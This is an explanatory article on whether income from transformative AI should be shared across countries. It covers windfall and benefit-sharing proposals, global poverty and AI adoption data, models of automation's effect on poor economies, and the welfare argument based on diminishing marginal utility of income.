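# Should the Gains from Transformative AI Be Shared Across Countries? Welfare, Equality and Strategic Arguments

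## What would be shared, between whom, and for what reasons

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work, with effects on the economy at least as large as those of industrialisation. If companies build such systems, much of the income will go, at least at first, to the systems' owners, most of whom live in a few countries. Philosophers, economists and policy researchers disagree about whether these owners and their governments should share some of that income with people abroad, and if so, how much and with whom. Some who favour sharing point out that a given sum does more good for the poor than for the rich. Others think large gaps between people are bad in themselves. Since about 2024, a few writers have also treated sharing as a way for a government to get something it wants, such as another country's agreement to safety rules.

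### Transformative AI and windfall

The term "transformative AI" goes back at least to 2016, when Karnofsky used it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a wider term than "superintelligence". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including those that mention the industrial revolution, because nobody had said what would make a change comparable to it.

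Also requiring that the AI be able to do most economically valuable work makes the definition of transformative AI less vague. But a system might have this ability and still change the economy little for years, because laws forbid its use or customers do not trust it. The arguments for sharing depend on the economic effect as well as the ability, since without the effect there is not much to share.

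"Windfall" is a narrower term than "gains". *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) uses it for profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Its example is a firm with profits of $5 trillion in 2060, a little under 2 percent of an assumed world output of $268 trillion. The gains from AI also include cheaper medicines and better advice for farmers, and competition between AI firms could make those gains large while keeping profits small. Someone can therefore favour sharing the gains widely and still doubt that there will ever be a windfall.

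### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to help people in other countries obtain AI's gains, economic or otherwise, and obtain them sooner. Ordinary trade also spreads gains, but it counts only when someone sets out to widen or speed up that spread. The report distinguishes three things that a giver can share.

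One thing that could be shared is the resources used to build AI: computing power, data, trained people, and knowledge of how to train a model. As part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, for instance, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local entrepreneurs and organisations that develop AI services.

A giver can also share access to finished systems through an app, through an interface on which others build their own software, or by publishing the model itself. Charging less in low-income countries would be another form of shared access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, and Dennis and colleagues put the cost of a year's subscription at a fifth or more of average yearly income per person in those countries.

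Or the giver can share the financial proceeds. An AI company might give part of its profits in cash to poor households through a charity such as GiveDirectly.

Who gains depends partly on what is shared. Cash can go straight to the people who need it most, and they can spend it on anything. Computing power helps local developers first, and the rest of the population later if those developers build something useful. It does little for a country without engineers to use it. Access to AI systems requires an internet connection, which about a third of the world's people don't reliably have. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent were online in 2023. How to divide the gains among countries is also unsettled. Equal shares for every state would give Tuvalu as much as India, while shares based on population would send most of the money to a few very large countries. Another open question is whether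 to pay governments or bypass them.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) had already made a similar classification in *Democratising AI*. They found that people who call for the "democratisation" of AI may mean its use, development, profits or governance. The first three match access, resources and money. Governance, a say in how companies build and deploy AI, is different because whoever gives others a say has less control afterwards. This is called power sharing. Examples include giving others a veto over new systems or a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow the holder to run it without further permission. The line between power sharing and the other three kinds of sharing is blurry, since a large enough grant of money that the giver cannot take back also shifts power.

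### Poverty, incomes and the location of the industry

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. According to its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people fall below that line in 2026, or one person in ten, the same share as in 2019. About 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day. If economies grow only as fast as they did over the past decade, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now, and 87 percent of them will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places with conflict and weak institutions, or both.

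The United Nations Development Programme instead measures poverty by hardships such as missed schooling and the lack of clean water or electricity, and counts 1.2 billion people in acute poverty. That figure had risen for the first time, The Straits Times reported in October (*Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation*, 2026). Population growth accounts for part of the rise, and 33 countries cut their poverty rates.

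The gap in consumption between the extremely poor and the average person in the world has grown. The average person consumes $22 a day and the average extremely poor person $1.95, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026. In 1990 the figures were $13 and $1.80. Some of this widening comes from the definition of extreme poverty, because people who rise above $3.00 a day leave the group, so its average can never pass $3.00. Bringing 811 million people from $1.95 up to $3.00 would take about $310 billion a year in the same price-adjusted dollars, if every dollar reached the right person.

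By the World Bank thresholds that Dennis and colleagues cite, a low-income country has a national income of at most $1,145 per head, and a high-income country has more than $14,005. Any high-income country therefore has over twelve times the income per head of any low-income country. These thresholds are not adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, so the gap in what people can buy is smaller than this ratio suggests.

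Some 5.6 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), and few of them live near a leading AI firm. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as the main countries with companies at the frontier, while firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them. This has not changed much. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download come from China.

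The United States and China also control far more computing power than any other country. Further up the supply chain, single companies dominate some stages. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print patterns on advanced chips, and the American firm NVIDIA leads in chip design. Control over parts of this chain gives a few other places some leverage. When the United States restricted exports of chip technology to China, it had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most poor countries have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

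### One giver and two possible recipients

Who should receive the money can depend on the reason for sharing it, as an invented case shows. Suppose a rich country has $10 billion a year to give away and is considering two recipients, each with 20 million people. One is a poor country whose people live on about $2 a day and produce nothing the giver wants. The other is a middle-income country whose people live on about $20 a day and whose factories are the only source of a chemical needed to make advanced chips.

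Under the welfare argument, the money should go where it raises well-being most. Ten billion dollars comes to $500 a year for each person in the poor country, or about $1.37 a day, which would lift them from $2 a day to roughly $3.37. They would still be far poorer than people in the middle-income country, so even the last dollar would do more good in the poor country, and by this argument the poor country should receive all the money.

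The equality argument, on which large or unchosen gaps between people are bad or unjust in themselves, also favours the poor country here. But the two arguments can disagree if most of what the giver sends to the poor country is lost to bad roads and corrupt officials. If a dollar received is worth ten times as much to someone on $2 a day as to someone on $20, the welfare argument favours the middle-income country once more than nine in ten of those dollars are lost. Someone who cares about equality still has a reason not to switch, because money for the middle-income country would narrow its gap with the giver but widen its lead over the poor country, whose people are the furthest behind and did nothing to bring that about.

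The two arguments can also differ over the amount. Let AI double incomes in the giving country while nothing changes in the other two. The $10 billion does exactly as much good in the poor country as it did before, but the gap is now much larger, and for a believer in equality that alone is a reason to send more. (The giver would also miss the money less, so the welfare argument allows for a larger gift too. But it does so because giving has become cheaper, and the gap itself plays no part.)

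If the giver shares for strategic reasons, the poor country gets nothing because it has nothing to trade. The money goes to the middle-income country, and the amount depends on that country's outside option, which is what it can expect to get if it refuses the deal. If a rival power would pay $4 billion a year for the chemical, the giver has to offer slightly more than that and can keep the rest. Without a rival buyer, the price falls, even if the country's people live modestly. The poor would probably do worse in reality than in this example, because the known chokepoints in the chip industry are mostly in rich economies.

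Actual programmes mix these reasons. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and the United States pledged $100 million through a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Dennis and colleagues read both as signs that the leading states see strategic value in generosity. The motive affects whether support continues, even if a family with a new clinic may not care why a foreign government paid for it. A government that wanted a chemical in return has little reason to keep paying once a substitute appears.

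Dennis and colleagues add one more motive, technological self-determination, which is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. They class it as altruistic, along with economic growth. This motive mostly affects the form that sharing takes. A government that worries about dependence on foreign AI will often prefer engineers and computing power to a cheap subscription that the seller can cancel.

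### How the debate arose

Much of the early work came from Oxford. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn circulated a paper on policy for superintelligent AI in 2016 and published it in 2020. They proposed, among other things, that everyone exposed to the risks of the transition to superintelligent AI should receive some share of the benefits. In 2019, Dafoe and Flynn, with O'Keefe and other colleagues, proposed that AI firms pledge in advance to donate a large part of any windfall. Their reasons mainly concerned lost jobs, concentrated wealth and social stability. They make the international case in a few sentences near the end of the paper, saying that the effects of automation will cross borders and that, given global inequality, the money would do more good if it did too. This is the welfare argument, although they do not develop it.

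The strategic argument, that leading states could share benefits to dissuade others from pursuing risky AI programmes of their own, came later. Dennis and colleagues credit the idea to Justen (2024), and their 2025 GovAI report presents strategic motives alongside altruistic ones. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, July 2026) returns to the moral question and gives five arguments for wide sharing. They are based on human rights and essential goods, the global benefit that would otherwise be wasted, the luck of where a person is born, the shared "tree of knowledge" on which every invention draws, and the injustice of global economic institutions.

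Their conclusion, which they call the Central Claim, is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology. They introduce it with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, during which mothers and babies died who might have been saved. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every other manufacturer use its patent for the three-point seat belt free of charge.

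The word "materially" makes the claim demanding, because an opportunity to benefit is not enough if a person cannot use it, as with a free AI tutor in a village without electricity. The claim is otherwise modest. It does not require equal shares and allows inventors to earn more than others, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject a moral right to keep the benefits exclusively. They do not prescribe a method, so markets, aid, free access and a global fund could all satisfy the claim if people actually benefit. They also do not say how much each person should get, beyond "something significant" in a world like the present one. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

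The argument from human rights no longer applies once everybody's basic needs are met, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede, but the arguments from global benefit and from the luck of birth still do. The argument from global benefit is close to the welfare argument, and the argument from the luck of birth is a form of the equality argument. None of the five arguments makes a person's claim depend on what their government can offer in return. The poor country in the example has a claim under the Central Claim, and the chemical does not strengthen its richer neighbour's claim, except perhaps as a contribution to making AI.

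## Whether the gains would stay in a few countries

Anyone who calls for sharing AI's gains assumes that, without a deliberate effort, the gains would stay mostly in a few countries or reach the others late. Economists disagree about whether this is true. In some of their models, AI leaves poor countries worse off than before. But most past inventions did far more for the people who used them than for their inventors, and anyone with a decent internet connection can already use some AI systems for free.

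### How a poor country could lose outright

Many poor countries earn their export income from cheap labour or raw materials. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) analyses what happens to such countries when a new technology requires less of either. In the paper's simplest model of labour-saving technology, a poor country has only workers, who make simple goods, such as textiles, that the country exports in exchange for consumption goods. Rich countries combine the simple goods with capital, which here includes machines, software and the skills of educated people.

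World output in the model is Y = KᵅL¹⁻ᵅ, where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital owners. Workers everywhere get the rest, so the wage is (1 − α)Y/L. For the poor country, this wage is also its terms of trade, the amount of imports it gets per unit of exports.

Automation raises α, because machines take over tasks that workers used to do. The wage can rise or fall, because world output grows but labour's share of it shrinks. Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker then rises by 7 percent, from 1.32 to 1.41, but the wage falls by 11 percent, from 0.79 to 0.71. The poor country owns no capital, so its income also falls by 11 percent.

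In this example the owners of capital gain about twice as much as the workers lose, so they could compensate every worker in full and still keep more than half of their gain. A government can arrange this within one country by taxing the winners. But the poor country's government cannot tax people who live elsewhere, and Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global institution could do it either. They also doubt that governments focused on their own citizens would agree to such transfers.

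The result depends on how much capital there is. Wages fall only if the ratio of capital to labour is below e raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4. With eight units of capital per worker, the same change in α would raise the wage by almost 3 percent, because output would grow by 23 percent. Higher returns also attract investment, so capital accumulates. If production needs only capital and labour, and the long-run interest rate stays the same, workers end up better off in the long run. But production also needs land and minerals, whose owners may take the gains instead. In the extreme case where machines can replace workers completely, Korinek and Stiglitz find that all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources.

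Similar reasoning applies to countries that export raw materials, if AI helps factories and transport networks use less of them. An oil exporter that buys its food abroad could suffer badly, while a country with rare earth metals might do well. Korinek and Stiglitz also think China could be among the winners, because its economy no longer depends so heavily on cheap labour.

AI will not necessarily lower wages. Some inventions raise the demand for workers, as microscopes and thermometers did by letting people see or measure what they could not before. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI may reduce that demand on a large scale, and that even a 10 percent chance of this would be reason enough to prepare.

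### Monopoly profits and foreign owners

AI software costs a great deal to develop and almost nothing to copy, so a single firm can serve the whole world. A firm with many users also collects more data, which it can use to improve its product and keep rivals out. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to produce large rents (profits above what a competitive market would allow), and they worry that a few "superstar countries" will collect them. Taking part in the industry does not guarantee a share of those rents. Kenyan gig workers who labelled data to train frontier models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, according to the World Bank, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

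Who owns capital and AI matters more as wages shrink. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider AI that does every economically valuable task, not just most of them, better than people. They expect labour's share of income to fall steeply once such AI exists, and the share of physical capital, such as computer hardware and robots, to rise towards 100 percent. In their framework, foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI, and the income from that part goes abroad.

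In a hypothetical country where wages make up half of output and foreigners own 60 percent of everything else, residents keep 70 percent of output. If automation cuts the wage share to 10 percent and the ownership shares don't change, residents keep only 46 percent, and output has to grow by more than half for them to be as well off as before. It may well grow by that much, since transformative AI would probably speed up growth a lot. Residents would then be richer than before but much further behind the foreign owners.

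A government could tax foreign-owned factories and robots on its own soil. It has less to tax when the AI runs in a data centre abroad and local customers pay by subscription. This is one reason Korinek and Stiglitz want new international rules that let countries tax digital transactions within their borders.

### The objection that sharing would be redundant

In the past, innovators have kept very little of the value they created. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that they captured about 2.2 percent of it as extra profits between 1948 and 2001. By this estimate, they captured about 7 percent at the start, and those profits then shrank by roughly a fifth each year as rivals caught up. Almost all the rest of the value went to customers, mainly through lower prices.

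Nordhaus also asked what investors must have believed during the dot-com boom, when the value of "new economy" firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In his example, from NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a rise of that size makes sense if the sector's productivity growth jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year and the firms could keep 90 percent of the resulting gains. He estimates that American businesses as a whole keep about 2 percent of the gains from their innovations.

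AI has also spread faster than earlier technologies. According to the World Bank, rich countries used the steam engine for about 80 years before poorer countries adopted it widely, and the lag was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries. The price of using advanced models has fallen considerably since then, and developers anywhere can download models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral and adapt them to local languages.

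Poor countries get all this without paying to develop it. The biggest American AI companies will probably spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a school in Ghana can use the results for a few dollars. Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gave Ghanaian students nearly a year of extra learning from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at about $5 per student. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said at the launch of its report that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

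If markets would spread the gains across countries unaided, deliberate sharing looks redundant. A donor who pays for AI subscriptions in a country where people would soon have bought or downloaded something similar adds little, and may drive out a local firm that was about to sell to them.

Nordhaus's estimate supports only part of this objection. It divides the gains between the makers and the buyers of a product in one rich country, and does not show where the buyers live. People who use AI more get more of the buyers' share. The estimate also does not rule out losses of the kind Korinek and Stiglitz describe. A Bangladeshi garment worker might gain a free translation app but lose her job to a robot in Ohio. AI firms might also keep more of the gains than innovators did in the last century, because of the advantages of scale and data. That is less certain, since AI companies now compete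 strongly and some give their models away.

### Electricity, skills and speed

A free AI model is no use without electricity, which fewer than half of the people in low-income countries have, according to the World Bank. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people do not have mobile internet. About 300 million of them live out of range of a signal, and the other 3.1 billion live within range but don't connect, partly because of the cost.

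Markets may be slow to fix this, because the customers who lack these things are often unprofitable to serve. Many governments require electricity companies to sell power to rural households below cost, and then reimburse them late or not in full. The companies lose money on each extra unit they sell, so they limit the hours of supply. Extending a mobile network to a poor, thinly populated region is also expensive and brings in little revenue. Governments could pay for both, but the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that much of the developing world has high public debt and little money for costly AI programmes.

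People also need skills to use the AI tools they have access to. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only the businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. Tools can also be poorly suited to the countries where they are used. A medical AI system in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it had learned what doctors do in rich countries.

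New technologies are reaching poor countries sooner after their invention, but this doesn't show how much people there use them. The World Bank notes that the gap in intensity of use between richer and poorer countries has widened with each new general-purpose technology. Cheap access to AI also might not last. Among new AI models that researchers consider notable, the share that anyone can download has fallen steadily since 2020.

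These points are a good answer to the claim that markets will do everything, but they give much less support to the idea of giving away AI subscriptions. If the obstacle is a missing power line, the useful gift is a power line or the money to build one. AI profits could pay for it, but donors were giving this kind of aid long before AI.

### What the data on jobs and use show

The World Bank's 2026 report has some of the broadest data on how present AI affects countries at different income levels, with a measure of job exposure for 137 countries. To measure exposure, researchers break each occupation into tasks, and experts or language models judge whether generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) could do or help with each task. By this measure, AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in high-income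 countries. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and more than 18 percent in advanced economies (Roy 2026, *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*).

Rich countries have more jobs at risk from AI and slightly more jobs that AI could improve. But measures of exposure cover only what AI could do with today's jobs. They leave out the tasks that AI will create and whether anyone uses the technology.

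Countries differ far more in their use of AI than in their exposure to it. The table below combines the World Bank's estimates of ChatGPT use with figures on internet access and cost from *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a Center for Global Development post written for a United Nations Development Programme project.

| Country group | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | People with internet access | Cost of fixed broadband, as a share of average monthly income |
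|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25% | 93% | 1% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 80% | 3% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | 52% | 8% |
| Low-income | 0.7% | 27% | 31% |

An internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure to AI was only about three times as high. Since far fewer people in low-income countries are online, the gap per inhabitant was over a hundred to one. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the estimates count internet addresses in website traffic, and one person in a rich country often has several devices. The estimates also miss much of the traffic from China, which makes the upper-middle-income figure too low. AI has also changed a good deal since April 2025.

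The World Bank surveyed 392 businesses in the United States and about 3,800 in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. In the United States, 34 percent had recently used a chatbot in their operations, compared with an average of 20 percent in the other six countries. The shares were fairly close among small firms, those with 5 to 19 workers, at 24 and 17 percent. The gap was much wider for larger firms and for more demanding uses. About 42 percent of larger American firms used AI agents or automated whole processes with AI, compared with 14 percent in the six developing countries.

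The survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, so the survey leaves out a large part of the workforce. The gap in use at work is probably wider than the survey found.

Richer countries also score higher on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2024. The Center for Global Development uses the index to argue that these countries can gain more from AI and cope better with the disruption. By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries that had. A strategy is easy to publish and may change nothing, so this is weaker evidence than the figures on electricity or AI use.

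Evidence of lost work is mixed. After ChatGPT's launch, demand for jobs that AI can automate fell, but by much less in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. On a large freelancing website cited by the World Bank, clients sent 39 percent less work to developing countries in 2025, and the drop was concentrated in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies find no effect on outsourcing, or suggest that AI could increase it by making outsourced workers more productive. The Philippines has a lot at stake because about 1.3 million people there work in call centres and similar services.

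### From present AI to full automation

Economists usually project AI's effect on growth by estimating how much it speeds up particular tasks and multiplying by those tasks' share of the economy. When this method is applied to 52 countries, the projected productivity gains are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two-thirds of the difference comes from wider use of AI in advanced economies, so the gap could shrink if poorer countries caught up.

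In the most optimistic of the scenarios that the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still catch up in relative terms, but more slowly. Their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, and if those rates lasted, the ratio between the two groups' total outputs would take about 56 years to halve instead of about 25. The gap in dollars could still widen, since 3.6 percent of a large income can be more than 4.9 percent of a small one. These averages also give India's growth far more weight than Malawi's, and part of the growth in poor countries comes from population growth.

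These projections describe AI that affects a limited set of tasks, mostly in offices, with roughly today's patterns of use, so they offer little evidence about transformative AI. The pattern of exposure could even reverse. Poor countries have few exposed jobs because most of their people work with their hands in farming, trade and small workshops, and this protects them only while machines cannot do such work cheaply. Growiec and colleagues think robots may lag behind software for a while, which would favour manual workers. During that period, countries that export manufactured goods could see their terms of trade improve, because the office work they buy from abroad would become cheap while the goods they sell stayed expensive. If robots then caught up, the losses in Korinek and Stiglitz's model would become much more likely.

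The clothing industry shows how hard it is to predict when such a change will happen. The Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 percent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment sector by 2030. But the World Bank notes that automatic cutting and sewing machines have existed for decades and that factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use them, because workers there cost less. The 60 percent figure therefore looks too high for 2030. Low wages protect these workers less against robots in rich countries. If those robots became cheap enough, retailers could buy from factories closer to home, and Bangladeshi workers would lose their jobs even if their own employers never bought a machine.

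### Correcting a divergence or speeding a convergence

If AI takes away the income of countries that depend on cheap labour, sharing would have to replace that income for as long as the loss lasts. People would need money or a stake in the machines that had replaced their work, not just cheap access to chatbots. Growiec and colleagues similarly argue that, under full automation, only policies aimed at the ownership of capital such as computing power and robots, or at the income from it, would reduce inequality effectively. Examples include giving everyone a share of capital or paying everyone a basic income out of capital taxes. Across borders, this would mean large and lasting transfers from the countries where the owners live.

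If markets are already spreading the gains, a sharing programme adds only the time it saves and the benefits to people whom markets would have missed. Suppose a tutor like Rori would reach every school in a country by 2040 without help, and a grant gets it there by 2035. Pupils gain five years of better lessons and any later benefits from them. This is a smaller gain than bringing the tutor to a country that would never have had it, but for a child who is ten in 2035, five years is most of her remaining schooling. Programmes of this kind can be cheap. The World Bank cites a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries in which telling firms how others had successfully used AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled revenues.

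Some countries may need help adopting AI, others may need compensation for losses it causes, and some may need both. Bangladesh, for example, could lose export orders in the same decade that its children get good AI tutors. On present evidence, the case for speeding up the spread of AI is easier to make, because the gaps in electricity, internet access and AI use are large and measurable. The case for compensation rests mostly on models of an economy that does not exist yet. It would be much stronger if robots became cheap, but factories might move before governments had proof that compensation was needed.

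## The welfare argument: what a dollar is worth to rich and poor

Economists have assumed since the nineteenth century that an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many. If so, some of the income from AI would do more good in poor countries than in the hands of its first owners. Put as an argument for sharing, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's well-being rises with income, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
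2. Everyone's well-being counts equally, wherever they live.
3. The gains from AI can reach people who are poorer than those who would otherwise keep them.
4. Therefore, sharing the gains raises total well-being.

Someone can reach this conclusion without caring about equality. Lawsky (2019), discussing tax law, explains that it is enough to add up people's well-being and assume that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more, given some further simplifying assumptions. Two common ones are that everybody turns income into well-being in the same way and that taking money from the rich does not shrink total income. Under these assumptions, total well-being is highest when all incomes are equal, so the argument supports far more than a modest gift. If redistribution weakens incentives or some money is lost in transfer, the argument supports stopping before incomes are equal. The conclusion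 also concerns only what would raise total well-being, and a person can accept it while denying that anyone has a duty to raise it.

### The utility function

How much more a dollar is worth to a poor person depends on how fast its value falls as income rises. Economists usually describe this with the function

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

where u is well-being and c is what a person consumes in a year, treated here as equal to income. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets the speed of the fall: when income rises by 1 percent, the value of the next dollar drops by about η percent. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. If η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, and economists use the logarithm of c instead. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $70,000 to $140,000.

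Under this function, a dollar is worth (rich income / poor income)^η times as much to the poorer of two people. For incomes of $70,000 and $1,000, that is 70 times as much at η = 1, about 586 times at η = 1.5 and 4,900 times at η = 2. An η of 2 is a strong assumption, because it implies that going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds more well-being than any further rise, even to $1 billion.

These ratios apply to a single dollar. If the richer person gives the poorer one $1,000, doubling the poorer person's income, the recipient gains 48 times as much welfare as the giver loses at η = 1, because each extra dollar is worth less as the recipient's income rises. Giving $10 each to a hundred equally poor people would keep the ratio close to 70.

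The comparison also depends on prices. Suppose goods cost a third as much in the poor country, so that $1,000 there buys what $3,000 buys in the rich one. People in the poor country then need an extra dollar less than their money income suggests, but the dollar also buys more. At η = 1 the two effects cancel. *Correction to “The Value of Money Going to Different Groups”* points out that the first effect is stronger when η is above 1, so at η = 2 the ratio falls from 4,900 to about 1,630. In the correction's example, a dollar is worth 75 times as much to a Kenyan on the mean income as to an American on the median salary, down from an earlier estimate of 230.

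### How researchers estimate η

One way to estimate η is to look at the choices people make about risk. Ord (2017), in *The value of money going to different groups*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a salary of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000. That person's η is 1. Someone with an η of 2 would accept a salary as low as $40,000 to avoid the gamble.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, estimated η by combining evidence from insurance, saving, consumer demand and income tax. Their central estimate is 1.5, and the confidence interval excludes 1, the value in British official guidance at the time. The tax method assumes that the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of well-being, which means that everyone pays the same percentage of income if η is 1 and the rich pay a higher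 percentage than the poor if η is higher.

Happiness surveys give somewhat lower figures. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2006) used six surveys in which people rated their happiness or satisfaction with life. It covered adults aged 30 to 55 and adjusted for sex, age, education, marriage, employment, country and year. Plotted against the logarithm of household income, the ratings lay close to a straight line, as an η of 1 predicts, though an η of 1.3 fitted slightly better. The published version (2008) gives estimates from 1.19 to 1.34 and a combined figure of 1.26, with data from over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005.

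Researchers can also estimate η by asking people directly. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans. Respondents compared $1,000 for a family like their own with larger sums for a similar family with twice the income. Someone who thinks $4,000 for the richer family would matter just as much has an η of 2. The average answer implied an η between 2.3 and 3, excluding people who denied that $1,000 means more to a poor family than to a rich one. Including them would lower the average a little.

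In the same survey, the median value depended heavily on the question. It ranged from 0.6, when respondents chose between spending now and next year, to 13.2, when they decided how much to give their grown-up children. Kimball and colleagues conclude that no single number describes all these choices. The comparison between families is more relevant to the welfare argument than a choice between two years of one's own life, although it measures only what people believe about other families.

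*Inequality aversion for climate policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2021) reviews 24 studies that infer η from government policies or from people's choices about how to distribute income. Most studies of domestic policy imply values between 1 and 2, while those based on foreign aid imply values below 1. The table shows what these estimates mean for the two people on $70,000 and $1,000, before any adjustment for prices.

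| Source | Evidence | η | Value of a dollar to the poorer person, relative to the richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The marginal utility of income* | Happiness surveys | 1.26 | About 210 times |
| Groom and Maddison | Insurance, saving, demand and taxes in the UK | 1.5 | About 586 times |
| Kimball and colleagues | Americans' comparisons between families | 2.3 to 3 | About 17,500 to 343,000 times |
| Del Campo and colleagues | Domestic policies | 1 to 2 | 70 to 4,900 times |
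| Del Campo and colleagues | Foreign aid | Above 0 to 1 | Up to 70 times |

The foreign aid figures are weak evidence about what money does for poor people, because they also reflect how much voters care about foreigners, who count fully in the welfare argument. Aid can also only show a minimum for η. If a donor who is 70 times as rich as the recipient keeps giving even though four-fifths of the money gets lost, the donor must think a dollar is worth at least five times as much to the recipient, which requires an η of at least 0.38. But η could be far higher, since the donor might have kept giving after even larger losses.

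A range of 1 to 2 seems reasonable for η, though the enormous ratios at the upper end deserve less trust. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons within one country, between people whose incomes differ by much less than a factor of 70. Layard and colleagues found that their straight line did not fit people with the very highest and lowest incomes, and left them out of the estimate. Nobody has established that η stays constant all the way down to $1,000 a year. Still, any η above zero means that a dollar is worth more to the poorer person, and the dispute is about how much more.

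### What growth does to the argument

Transformative AI would change the incomes that go into the formula. Suppose people in rich countries give away 1 percent of their income, and all incomes then grow by a factor of k. The gift becomes k times as large, but each dollar is worth only k^(−η) times as much to recipients. The gain from the transfer therefore changes by a factor of k^(1−η).

At η = 1 this factor is 1, so growth makes no difference. When η is above 1, growth shrinks the gain. If everyone becomes ten times as rich, giving 1 percent of rich people's income to the poor does about a third as much good as before at η = 1.5, and a tenth as much at η = 2. The person who lived on $1,000 now lives on $10,000, and a gift of $7,000 matters less to them than a gift of $700 did before.

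The argument becomes stronger if the rich grow richer and the poor do not. A tenfold rise in the incomes of the rich turns the $700 into $7,000 while the poor still live on $1,000, so at any η the same 1 percent can help ten people as much as it once helped one.

The likely cases lie in between. At η = 1.5, if poor people's incomes triple, rich people's incomes must grow more than fivefold for sharing a fixed percentage of them to do more good than it did at the start. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, incomes per person grow 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and 4.9 percent in developing ones. After twenty years at those rates, sharing a fixed percentage of rich countries' income would do about half as much good as at the start. But if automation cut a poor country's income by 11 percent, as in the example from Korinek and Stiglitz's model, each dollar would be worth 19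 percent more to its people.

So the welfare argument weakens if everyone grows rich together and η is above 1, and it is strongest if the gains stay in the countries where the AI companies are based.

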